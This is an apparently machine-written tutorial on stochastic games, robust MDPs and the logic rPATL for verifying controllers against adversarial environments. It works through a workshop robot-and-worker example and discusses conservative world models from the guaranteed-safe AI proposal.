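# Stochastic games for verifying controllers against adversarial environments

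## The basic model of a controller playing against its environment

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a system in which two or more parties make choices and chance decides the rest. Games used to verify controllers usually have two parties. One is the controller, such as the software that steers a robot or schedules jobs on a network. The other is the environment, which includes everything that acts on the system but is outside the designer's control, such as a person in the robot's way, an attacker, or a device from another manufacturer. The model lets the environment make the choices that are worst for the controller. Solving the game gives the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee whatever the environment does, and a strategy that guarantees it.

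Treating the environment as a player is a way to compute the worst case over everything it might do. The environment does not need to have goals, so it can include a gust of wind or a careless pedestrian who does not want to cause a collision.

### One decision maker, then two

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simpler relative of the stochastic game, with one decision maker and no opponent. It consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as a robot's position and battery charge. In each state the decision maker picks an action, which determines the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system reached that state.

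Suppose a robot has to carry a part across a workshop. It can take a long route and deliver the part with probability 0.85, or take a short route through an aisle where a worker is busy. On the short route, it succeeds with probability 0.99 if the worker keeps clear and 0.6 if the worker blocks the aisle.

To treat this as an MDP, the engineer needs a probability for the worker's behaviour. Suppose that the worker blocks one time in ten. The short route then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951, which is well above 0.85, so the robot should take it. (It remains the better route as long as the worker blocks less than about 36% of the time, since 0.99 − 0.39p falls to 0.85 at p ≈ 0.36.)

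To treat this as a game, the engineer drops the probability that the worker blocks the short route and lets the worker choose whether to block it. An adversarial worker always will, so the short route guarantees only a 0.6 probability of success, and the long route, at 0.85, is now the best choice. This guarantee holds however the worker behaves, but choosing the long route can lower the robot's chance of success. If the worker actually blocks one time in ten, the robot succeeds with probability 0.85 on the long route, when it could have had 0.951 on the short one.

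In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger define an MDP as a stochastic game in which one of the two players controls no states. They count chance as half a player, so they call an MDP a "1½-player game" and a stochastic game a "2½-player game".

### The turn-based game

In a turn-based game exactly one player chooses in each state, and that player sees everything that has happened so far. The definition of Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, comes to the following when there are two players:

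- a finite set S of states, split into S₁, where the controller chooses, and S₂, where the environment chooses;
- a finite set A of actions, with at least one action available in every state (A(s) stands for those available in state s);
- a transition function P, where P(s, a, t) is the probability that the system moves to state t after action a in state s;
- labels on the states, such as "goal" or "hazard", which serve to state what the controller should achieve.

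For each state s and available action a, the numbers P(s, a, t) add up to 1 over all t. The play starts in some state, the player who owns that state picks an action, chance picks the successor, and this goes on for ever. A final state is simply one that the play never leaves. The robot's game has four states:

| State | Who chooses | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | robot | long | delivered 0.85, failed 0.15 |
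| start | robot | short | aisle 1 |
| aisle | worker | clear | delivered 0.99, failed 0.01 |
| aisle | worker | block | delivered 0.6, failed 0.4 |
| delivered, failed | nobody | – | the play stays there |

Chatterjee and Henzinger define the same model slightly differently, using separate states for random choices. A player picks a successor state, and the random choice happens one step later. Kwiatkowska (2016) points out in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* that the two forms are equivalent.

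Requiring the players to take turns limits what the model can describe. In the example, the worker decides after the robot has entered the aisle and knows that it has. If both chose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, the game would be concurrent and would need different mathematics. The turn-based form still suits a fair number of systems. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, lists human-robot control and software that adapts to its surroundings among the examples.

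### Strategies, objectives and value

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's choice after every history, meaning every finite sequence of states and actions that can lead up to that player's turn. The choice may depend on the whole history, and it may be a probability distribution over actions rather than a single action. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it picks a single action after every history.

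Once both players have fixed their strategies, only chance remains, and every event has a definite probability. If only the controller has fixed its strategy, and that strategy is memoryless, Chatterjee and Henzinger note that the result is an MDP in which the environment is the only decision maker. An engineer who has already built such a controller can therefore find its worst-case behaviour without solving a game. For a robot programmed always to take the short route, the worst case is 0.6, the minimum over the worker's two actions. A game is needed when the controller's choices are still open and the engineer has to find the best ones.

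The objective defines what counts as success for the controller. Under a reachability objective, the controller tries to eventually reach a state in a set T of good states. Under a safety objective, it tries never to enter a set of bad states. The probability of staying safe for ever is 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state, so a method that solves one kind of objective also solves the other. *Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices are Easy to Solve* (Gimbert and Horn, 2008) describes a typical safety case. The states are those of a hardware component, random moves represent failures, and the two players are the software driver and the component's environment. The driver's best strategy minimises the probability of ever entering an error state, whatever the environment does. Other objectives concern expected amounts, such as the time or energy a task takes.

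The value of a state s is the best success probability that the controller can guarantee from there. Write σ for a strategy of the controller, π for a strategy of the environment, and Pr(s, σ, π) for the probability of reaching T from s when the two play σ and π. Then

V(s) = sup over σ of ( inf over π of Pr(s, σ, π) ).

The order matters in reading this. The controller settles on one strategy first, and the environment then replies with the strategy that hurts it most. (Supremum and infimum stand where one might expect maximum and minimum because in some games a player can only come arbitrarily close to the best figure. In finite turn-based games with a reachability objective the players can attain it.)

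The controller loses nothing by committing first. By a theorem of Donald Martin, which Chatterjee and Henzinger cite for a much wider class of games, the probability of success that the controller can guarantee and the probability of failure that the environment can guarantee add up to exactly 1. In the workshop, the robot can guarantee delivery with probability 0.85. The worker can guarantee failure with probability at least 0.15 by always blocking, since the robot's better reply is still the long route.

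### The equations for reachability values

For a turn-based game with good states T, the values satisfy one equation per state:

- V(s) = 1 if s is in T;
- V(s) = the maximum, over actions a in A(s), of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · V(t), if s is outside T and the controller chooses there;
- V(s) = the minimum, over actions a in A(s), of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · V(t), if s is outside T and the environment chooses there.

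The sum averages the successors' values, weighting each by the probability of moving to that successor. In the robot's game, T contains only the state "delivered", and the state "failed" has value 0. Working backwards gives V(aisle) = min(0.99, 0.6) = 0.6 and V(start) = max(0.85, 0.6) = 0.85.

Working backwards is possible here because the play never returns to a state it has left. Most models have loops, so the unknowns appear on both sides of the equations, which may then have more than one solution. For example, a robot in front of a door can wait, which leaves it where it is, or go through, which leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise. The equation for this state is V = max(V, 0.5), and every number from 0.5 to 1 satisfies it. The true value is 0.5, because a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal. In general, the values are the least solution of the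 equations (Parker, 2024, *PRISM-games*). Value iteration, the usual way to compute them, starts with 0 for every state outside T and applies the right-hand sides repeatedly, so the estimates approach the least solution from below.

In these games, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless. An optimal controller can therefore be a table with one action per state, and adding memory or randomness could not improve on it. However, an action that attains the maximum may still be the wrong choice for the table. At the door, where V = 0.5, waiting and going through both attain the maximum, but a controller that always waits there would succeed with probability 0.

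### Where the model came from

Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Its two players move simultaneously rather than in turns. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Stochastic game*, the players have opposed interests, there are finitely many states and actions, and the game has a positive probability of ending at every step. The game therefore ends with probability 1, and the expected payoffs are finite. Shapley proved that each such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, and he gave a procedure for finding them. MDPs are the special case in which only one player has choices to make.

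Turn-based games became a subject of their own in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. Computer scientists adopted the version in Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), in which a token moves along a graph. The max player moves the token at "max" vertices, the min player moves it at "min" vertices, and at "average" vertices it goes to each neighbour with equal probability. The game ends when the token reaches one of two sinks, and the max player wins if that sink is the one marked 1. Condon asked how hard it is to decide whether the max player wins with probability above ½ when both players play optimally. Her model became known as the simple stochastic game and is still the standard case for such questions.

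Verification researchers arrived at the same model from different problems. Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi had independently posed the problem of constructing a system that meets a given specification whatever inputs it receives. This amounts to finding a winning strategy in a turn-based game without chance. Michael Rabin solved it, as did Büchi and Lawrence Landweber. Separately, researchers had developed algorithms for checking probabilistic systems by the mid-1980s. Kwiatkowska dates their wide use to about 2000, when the program PRISM appeared with techniques for storing large models compactly. Practical software combined the two lines of work in March 2012. The conference version of *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, by Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2012), introduced methods for checking stochastic games with several players, along with an extension of PRISM,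 called PRISM-games, that implements them. Theoretical results on logics for such games already existed, and at least one earlier solver handled certain yes-or-no questions about them. Chen and colleagues claim novelty for the combination of a modelling language, automated checking of numerical properties, and case studies.

### Model checking and strategy synthesis

Probabilistic model checking automatically determines whether a model satisfies a precisely stated property. The properties are quantitative, such as Kwiatkowska's example that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰. A simulation samples some of the possible runs, whereas a model checker accounts for all of them, including rare combinations of choices and accidents that a tester would probably miss. For games, model checking determines whether the controller has a strategy that achieves a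 stated bound against every strategy of the environment, and strategy synthesis finds such a strategy. In the workshop example, the property "the robot can guarantee delivery with probability at least 0.8" is true, and synthesis returns the strategy "take the long route". If the bound is raised to 0.9, the property is false and no such strategy exists.

Any such guarantee holds only for the model, so "whatever the environment does" covers only the actions that the modeller included. Suppose that the worker can also leave a pallet across the long route, which cuts the robot's chance of success there to 0.5. The long route then guarantees 0.5 and the short one 0.6, so the value drops to 0.6 and the short route becomes the better choice. The probabilities are also assumptions. If the figure of 0.85 comes from seventeen successes in twenty trial runs, the true figure could well be 0.7, and then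 the robot can guarantee no more than 0.7, even if the program solved the equations exactly. The modeller must first decide whether to treat the worker as an adversary or as a random event that blocks the aisle one time in ten.

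## Which uncertainty to treat as an adversary

If an engineer treats an unknown as adversarial, the guarantee holds without statistics about that unknown, but the guaranteed figure drops, sometimes so far that it is useless. Both effects follow from one inequality.

### Why the guarantee covers every distribution

Suppose that the environment behaves at random, following a rule d that assigns a probability to each of its available actions after every history. A strategy of the environment may be exactly such a rule, so d is one of the strategies over which the game takes its infimum. For every strategy σ of the controller, therefore,

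inf over π of Pr(s, σ, π) ≤ Pr(s, σ, d).

Taking the supremum over σ on both sides gives the game value V(s) on the left and the value of the MDP in which the environment follows d on the right. Replacing a distribution with a free choice can therefore only lower the controller's value or leave it unchanged.

The inequality also applies to the strategy that a solver returns. If σ* is optimal in the game, then Pr(s, σ*, d) ≥ V(s) for every d. The rule d may change with the time of day or depend on what the robot did earlier, and the engineer does not need to know it. The proof assumes only that the environment has no actions beyond those in the model.

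By the same reasoning, if one set of environment strategies contains another, the larger set gives a lower or equal value. Restricting the environment can therefore raise the guaranteed value but not lower it, and the guarantee then covers fewer behaviours.

### What the guarantee costs the robot

In the workshop, the short route succeeds with probability 0.99 − 0.39p if the worker blocks the aisle with probability p. The long route succeeds with probability 0.85 regardless of p. The engineer might know only that p is between 0.05 and 0.3, which is an intermediate case between a worker who blocks at will and one with a known p. The worst case in that interval is p = 0.3, where the short route succeeds with probability 0.99 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.873.

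| Assumption about the worker | Short route guarantees | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| blocks at will | 0.6 | long (0.85) |
| blocks with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.873 | short |
| blocks with probability exactly 0.1 | 0.951 | short |

The free adversary corresponds to an interval for p from 0 to 1, and the MDP to an interval of zero width. The lower end has no effect on the guarantee. The choice of route depends on whether the upper end is below the break-even point, p ≈ 0.36, so a rough estimate of p can be enough to choose correctly.

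If the worker blocks one time in ten, planning for the worst case leads to about 100 extra failures in 1,000 deliveries. Planning with p = 0.1 selects the short route, which fails about 400 times in 1,000 if the worker always blocks, compared with about 150 for the long route. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely each kind of worker is, which the game does not model.

### Robust MDPs as games against nature

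The interval is an example of a robust MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. The controller plans for the worst member of the set, as if an adversary had chosen it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that Satia and Lave recognised the resemblance to stochastic games in the first paper on the subject, in 1973. The kind of game depends on how the unknown probabilities in different parts of the model are related.

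An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of sets 𝒫(s, a), one per state-action pair, so that nature can choose the distribution for each pair independently of the others. It is s-rectangular if it is a product of sets 𝒫(s), one per state. Nature's choices in different states are then still independent, but the distributions for two actions in the same state may depend on a common unknown. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

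An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. The controller picks action a in state s, which leads to an intermediate state (s, a). There nature picks a distribution from 𝒫(s, a), and chance draws the next state from it. For a reachability objective, the equation for a state outside the good set becomes

V(s) = max over a of ( min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₜ P(t) · V(t) ).

The sum is linear in P, so nature can always choose a worst-case P at a corner of the set. In the workshop, the corners are the two ends of the interval. The robust problem is therefore a finite turn-based game in which the worker has two actions, "block with probability 0.05" and "block with probability 0.3". Whenever the engineer specifies the uncertainty as upper and lower bounds on probabilities, the set has finitely many corners, so the controller again has an optimal deterministic, memoryless strategy.

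With an s-rectangular set, nature fixes the distributions for all actions of a state at once, before the controller's action is drawn. If the sets are also convex and closed, this is a concurrent game. Suppose a worker stands in the left of two parallel aisles with unknown probability p, and in the right one otherwise. A robot that always goes left succeeds with probability 0.99 − 0.39p, and one that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.39p. Either fixed choice guarantees only 0.6, but a robot that tosses a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.795 whatever p is. An (s,a)-rectangular model would let nature choose a separate p for each aisle the robot can pick. Nature could then always put the worker in the robot's aisle, and the guarantee would fall to 0.6.

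The environment in a game can choose differently each time the play returns to a state, whereas the usual robust MDP has one set of probabilities, unknown but fixed. Grand-Clément shows that this difference does not matter for discounted rewards, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Both players then have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so the environment gains nothing by changing its choice between visits. For long-run average rewards, the two models are still equivalent when the uncertainty sets are (s,a)-rectangular and finite. Results on concurrent games carry over less directly to s-rectangular sets, because optimal play in those games can depend on the opponent's past moves.

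### When one hidden cause links several states

Rectangularity makes the computation manageable by allowing nature a separate worst case in every state, which can give it far more power than the real environment has. Suppose a robot must pass through a north aisle and then a south aisle, and one worker spends the whole shift in one of them. The robot gets through each aisle with probability 0.99 when it is clear and 0.6 when it is blocked. Either way, the robot gets through both with probability 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. The rectangular model allows the worker to block both aisles, which cannot happen in reality, and so gives a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If a detour succeeds with probability 0.5, a controller optimized for the rectangular model takes the detour, and the robot completes 50% of its deliveries instead of 59.4%.

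A hidden cause does this damage only if different settings of it are worst in different states. If a wet floor makes every aisle harder to cross, the worst cases for the separate aisles can all happen together. Grand-Clément gives a more general result for models in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown ones, nature chooses the unknown ones independently, and rewards do not depend on the next state. In these models, letting nature choose separately for every state and action does not change the worst-case reward. The worst choice for each unknown distribution depends on where it leads, so it is the same whichever state the system is leaving.

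A rectangular model also leaves nothing for the controller to learn, since what happens in one state carries no information about the others. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the same biased coin determines the next state at every step. The controller does not know the bias and in effect bets on each toss. The best memoryless strategy guarantees an average loss of no more than 1/3 per step. A controller that observes one toss and then always bets on the side that came up loses at most 1/4 per step from then on.

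If the model keeps the link, even computing the worst case of a fixed controller can be NP-hard for arbitrary linked sets, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known or expected. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes uses the problem of finding a closed tour that visits every point of a network exactly once. Nature chooses transition probabilities along the network's connections, subject to the constraint that the average time until the system returns to its starting point is at most the number of points. The controller earns a reward on each return, so nature delays the return as long as possible. Nature can achieve the maximum delay every time only if such a tour exists, so an algorithm that computes the worst case can also solve the tour problem.

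Sometimes a small change to the states is enough. In the two-aisle workshop, the modeller can record in the state whether the worker was in the north aisle and, if so, remove the "block" action in the south aisle. The result is an ordinary turn-based game with the correct value, 0.594.

### Deciding between an adversary and a probability

In most models, the engineer needs to treat some unknowns as adversaries and others as random events, and has to decide separately for each one. For example, the worker may be a player in the game while dropping a part has a fixed probability.

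Modelling the environment as an adversary is most clearly justified when it contains someone who wants the system to fail. Parker mentions attackers of security protocols and malicious participants in distributed consensus algorithms, which several computers use to agree on a result. Such an opponent looks for the rare action that does the most harm, so frequencies from normal operation are a poor guide to its behaviour. A colleague who wants the delivery to succeed also has aims, but treating that colleague as an enemy ignores help that the robot could count on.

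When uncertainty does not come from someone with aims, the usual reason to model it with a probability is a measured, stable frequency, such as the failure rate of a well-tested component. Fluctuation alone does not rule out using a probability. Grand-Clément proves that if the transition probabilities are drawn afresh at every step, and the controller does not see the draws, the expected reward depends only on their average. A worker who blocks with probability 0 on half the trips and 0.2 on the other half has the same effect on expected reward as one who always blocks with probability 0.1. Using the average becomes a problem when the average itself is uncertain, or when one draw persists through several steps and becomes a hidden cause of the kind described above.

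A measured frequency may also change because other agents react to the controller. The standard way to apply single-agent methods to other agents is to treat them as part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this simplification is exact while their behaviour stays the same and fails once they are learning too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers, who might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A million safe test miles would then be weaker evidence that the next million will be safe. In the workshop, workers who discover that the robot always stops for them may step into the aisle more often. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the short route succeeds with probability 0.834 and is no longer the better one. A model of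 human behaviour fitted to past observations may become wrong for the same reason, however well it fits them.

The result also depends on what the adversary can see, which accounted for the difference between 0.795 and 0.6 in the parallel aisles. An engineer who is unsure what it can see can let it see more than it probably does. The added information gives the adversary more strategies, so by the monotonicity argument the result is still a valid lower bound. It is therefore reasonable to start with a turn-based game, in which the environment sees the controller's choice before it replies, and to move to a concurrent game only if the bound is too low.

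### Conservative world models in guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every possible future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate these effects conservatively, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.

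Their formal definition is close to a robust MDP. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system observes. They consider people too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest using nondeterminism for them. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. Treating a worker as an adversary does this if the model includes all the worker's possible actions. By the inequality at the start of this section, the guarantee then holds whatever the worker's habits are and however they change.

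The adversary does not account for actions that the model leaves out, such as leaving a pallet on the long route, or for errors in fixed numbers such as the 0.99. Solving the game cannot check whether the model over-approximates the real environment, so the modeller has to establish this for each part of the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a controller provably meets a specification over n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The controller then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000, so even a small chance of error at each step greatly weakens the guarantee over a long run. ε is also an estimate, and an event that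 nobody thought to model is probably missing from the data behind it too.

They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them more likely to be true. Their other proposal is more useful in practice: monitor the system while it runs, and hand over to a backup controller when observations contradict the model. The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. A monitor can detect the pallet, but this only helps if there is still time to react.

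### Vacuous bounds and timid controllers

The main complaint about worst-case modelling is that the worst case is often absurd. Suppose that the robot has to pass through ten aisles in a row, each with the same figures as before. The guaranteed probability of getting through all ten varies enormously with what the worker may do:

| Assumption about the worker | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| may block every aisle | 0.006 |
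| blocks at most three aisles | 0.201 |
| blocks each aisle with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.257 |
| blocks at most one aisle | 0.548 |
| blocks each aisle with probability 0.1, independently | 0.605 |

A guarantee of 0.006 is true but almost useless to the engineer. A value of 0 is worse, and can arise, for example, when the worker has an action that permanently closes every route. Every strategy is then optimal, including one that never leaves the start, so the engineer can't use the game to choose a sensible controller over a bad one.

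A related problem is that the controller can be too cautious. If the objective is never to collide, and the worker may step in front of the robot anywhere, the best strategy may be to stay parked. That strategy is correct for the stated objective, but the robot delivers nothing. The objective is partly at fault because it gives no credit for deliveries, but an unrestricted adversary makes this outcome much more likely.

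One remedy is to limit how many times the adversary can deviate. In a model known as "lightning does not strike twice", the transition probabilities follow a nominal estimate except for at most k deviations in each run. Grand-Clément turns this into a turn-based game by adding a counter to the state. The game has k + 1 copies of the original states, each deviation moves the play to the next copy, and the last copy allows only the nominal probabilities. This enlarges the game only modestly for small k, but the controller must be able to detect each deviation, because its best action may depend on how many are left. For example, a robot can see that someone is standing in the aisle, but it would have a hard time telling a run of bad luck from a motor whose failure rate has just doubled.

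A budget also needs a justification. If the worker blocks each aisle independently with probability 0.1, more than one of the ten is blocked on about 26% of trips, and the guarantee of 0.548 does not apply to those trips. A budget of three is exceeded on only about 1.3% of trips, but its guarantee is lower than the interval's. Budgets suit cases with a physical limit, such as a single worker who cannot reach another aisle before the robot is through. An interval is more natural when the frequency is unknown. Engineers can derive one from trial runs, though there is some chance that the true value lies outside it.

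The modeller can also make an assumption about the environment's behaviour, for example that the worker leaves a blocked aisle within a minute. The guarantee then holds only as long as the assumption does, which a monitor can check. If the objective is "if the worker always leaves within a minute, the robot delivers", the robot can satisfy it by trapping the worker in the aisle, because the objective doesn't require a delivery when the assumption is false. It is safer to remove the option of staying longer from the worker's actions, after checking that the worker is physically able to leave in every state where the model requires it.

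## Stating what a controller can guarantee in the logic rPATL

After deciding which unknowns to treat as adversaries, the engineer has to state what the controller should guarantee in a form that a program can check. This can be done in a temporal logic, whose formulas describe how a system develops over time, for example that a robot eventually delivers its part or never enters a hazardous area. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) for MDPs and probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards (rPATL) for stochastic games.

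### Why PCTL is not enough

In an MDP, the PCTL formula P≥0.8 [F delivered], where F means "eventually", is true if the part is eventually delivered with probability at least 0.8 under every strategy of the decision maker. The formula cannot separate one party's choices from another's, so to use PCTL on the workshop, the engineer would have to merge the robot and the worker into a single decision maker. The probability of delivery would then range from 0.6, when the robot takes the short route and the worker blocks it, to 0.99, when the worker keeps clear. The robot's guaranteed 0.85 differs from both because it takes the best case over the robot's choices and the worst case over the worker's.

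Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for games without probabilities, has an operator that makes this separation. Writing ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ in front of an objective means the players in the coalition C can achieve it whatever the other players do. PATL combined this operator with probability bounds, and Chen and colleagues later added expected rewards to obtain rPATL.

### The grammar

rPATL has two kinds of formula. A state formula φ is true or false in a state, and a path formula ψ is true or false of a whole play.

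```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P⋈q [ψ] | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r}⋈x [F⋆ φ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

Here a is a label such as "delivered", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The bound q is a probability, x is a non-negative number, and k is a number of steps. The letter r names a quantity such as energy, and ⋆ is one of three conventions explained below.

| Formula | Read aloud |
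|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.8 [ψ] | the robot can ensure that ψ happens with probability at least 0.8, whatever the others do |
| X φ | φ holds in the next state |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some point, and φ₁ holds until then |
| φ₁ U≤k φ₂ | the same, with φ₂ holding within k steps |
| F φ | eventually φ (short for "true U φ") |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ R{energy}≤5 [F⋆ φ] | the robot can ensure that the expected energy used before φ first holds is at most 5 |

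The grammar has no G ("always") operator, but an engineer can express "always" by reversing the probability bound. For example, "the robot can avoid a collision forever with probability at least 0.99" is written ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F collision]. An engineer who wants a number instead of a yes or no can write ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F delivered], and the program returns the value, 0.85.

### The order of the quantifiers

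The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] is true in a state if

there is a strategy for the coalition such that, for all strategies of the other players, ψ happens with probability at least q.

As in the definition of the value, the coalition commits to a strategy first and the other players respond, and they may coordinate with one another. In a workshop with three robots, a guarantee for the first robot alone has to hold even if the other two work together against it.

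If the coalition is empty, every player belongs to the opposition, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ P≥q means the same as PCTL's P≥q. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) states this equivalence for a more general pair of logics. If the coalition contains every player, only chance is outside its control.

### Checking a formula step by step

A model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. For ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.8 [F delivered], it proceeds as follows:

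1. It finds the states where the innermost subformula, "delivered", is true. There is only one.
2. It merges the players into two sides. The coalition's side controls every state in which a member of the coalition chooses, and the opposing side controls the rest. Chen and colleagues call the result the coalition game.
3. It solves this two-player game. The equations for reachability give 0.85 at the start, 0.6 in the aisle, 1 for "delivered" and 0 for "failed".
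4. It compares each value with the bound. The formula is true at the start and in "delivered", and false in the aisle and in "failed".

Only the third step depends on the path formula. For X φ, the program adds up the probabilities of the successors where φ is true. For a formula with a step bound of k, it applies the update k times. For an unbounded φ₁ U φ₂, it gives value 0 to every state where neither φ₁ nor φ₂ is true, then solves a reachability game with φ₂ as the target. If the formula sets an upper bound on the probability, such as P≤0.01, the coalition minimises the probability and its opponents maximise it.

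The outcome is a set of states, which an enclosing formula can use like any other label. Take

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [F ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [X delivered]].

The inner formula is true in "delivered" and in the aisle, where the worker can keep clear and so give the robot a 0.99 chance of delivering at the next step. The robot can enter the aisle with certainty, so the whole formula is true at the start. This means that the robot can reach a state where the worker could let it succeed but could also block it.

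### Three formulas about the workshop

| Formula | Value at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.8 [F delivered] | 0.85 | true |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F delivered] | 0.85 | false |
| ⟨⟨robot, worker⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F delivered] | 0.99 | true |

For the third formula, the opposing side controls no states, so the coalition game is an MDP. Together, the two players can deliver with probability 0.99 if the robot takes the short route and the worker keeps clear. This shows that the robot and the building are good enough for a 0.9 target, and that the worker's freedom to block is what prevents a guarantee. A real worker may not keep clear, so the robot's actual probability of delivering could be lower than 0.99. An engineer might do better to agree on a rule with the worker than to buy a more reliable robot.

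Comparing coalitions is also useful when there are many players. Aistis Šimaitis's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), reports an analysis he did with co-authors of a protocol in which five agents form teams to complete tasks. They computed how much reward coalitions of one to five agents could guarantee against the rest. Chen and colleagues also extended the logic so that the program searches for the coalition. Each player has a price, and the extended formula is true if some coalition within a stated budget can guarantee the bound.

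### From "cannot guarantee" to "can prevent"

Since the second formula is false, every strategy of the robot has a reply from the worker that brings the probability of delivery below 0.9. By itself, this allows the worker to need a different reply for each strategy, and so to need to know the robot's plan in advance. Martin's theorem rules this out, because it makes the value independent of which side commits first, a property called determinacy. For rPATL, Chen and colleagues derive the equivalence

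⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ] ≡ ¬⟨⟨all players outside C⟩⟩ P<q [ψ].

"The robot cannot guarantee 0.9" therefore means the same as "the worker has a single strategy that keeps the probability below 0.9 whatever the robot does". In the workshop, that strategy is to block every time, which limits the probability of delivery to 0.85 but does not rule delivery out.

The equivalence also depends on both sides having optimal strategies, as they do in finite turn-based games. The robot's optimal strategy guarantees a probability of at least q when the value is q or more, and the worker's optimal strategy keeps the probability below q when the value is below q. Without optimal strategies, the equivalence could fail when the value is exactly q, because the robot might come arbitrarily close to q without reaching it, while no single worker strategy could keep the probability below q.

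A false formula comes with a counterexample, a strategy for the worker that the engineer can examine. If the strategy is realistic, the design has a weakness, but if no worker could carry it out, the model gives the adversary too much freedom.

Whether a game is determined depends on the players' objectives. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, by Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, studies turn-based games in which a player has to make a whole PCTL formula true, which may contain several probability bounds. These games are not determined in general, so a controller may have no winning strategy even though the environment has no single strategy that always defeats it. In rPATL, each coalition operator has one path formula or one expected reward as its objective, and the program solves a separate game for each operator.

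### Rewards when the target is never reached

A reward structure assigns a non-negative number to each state. The program adds up these numbers along a play until the play first reaches the target, and the reward operator sets a bound on the expected total. "Reward" is a neutral term here and includes costs such as time or energy. A play that never reaches the target has no natural stopping point, so rPATL offers three conventions for it:

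| Operator | Total if the play never reaches the target | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| F∞ | infinite | time needed for a task that has to be completed |
| Fc | everything accumulated over the whole play | energy used, whether or not the task is completed |
| F0 | 0 | payment that is lost if the task is not completed |

The choice between F∞, Fc and F0 can change the best strategy. Suppose the long route uses 5 units of energy and the short one 2, with nothing used afterwards. Under F∞, the expected energy is infinite on both routes, because either can fail. Under Fc, it is 5 on the long route and 2 on the short one, so a robot that minimises energy takes the short route, although this guarantees delivery with probability only 0.6. F0 is a poor choice for energy because it counts a failed delivery as using none. It suits a fee of 10 that the robot earns only by delivering, for which the long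 route guarantees 8.5 on average and the short one 6.

A team-formation example in Šimaitis's thesis is starker. Two agents want to complete a task at the lowest expected cost while a third obstructs them. They can start a team at a cost of 50, or at a cost of 5 with a one-in-five chance of permanent failure. The third agent can force a restart half the time. Under F∞, the 5-cost option has infinite expected cost because it may never complete the task, so the best guarantee is 100, the cost of an average of two starts at 50 each. Under Fc, the 5-cost option is allowed to fail, and the guarantee drops to 25/3, or about 8.3.

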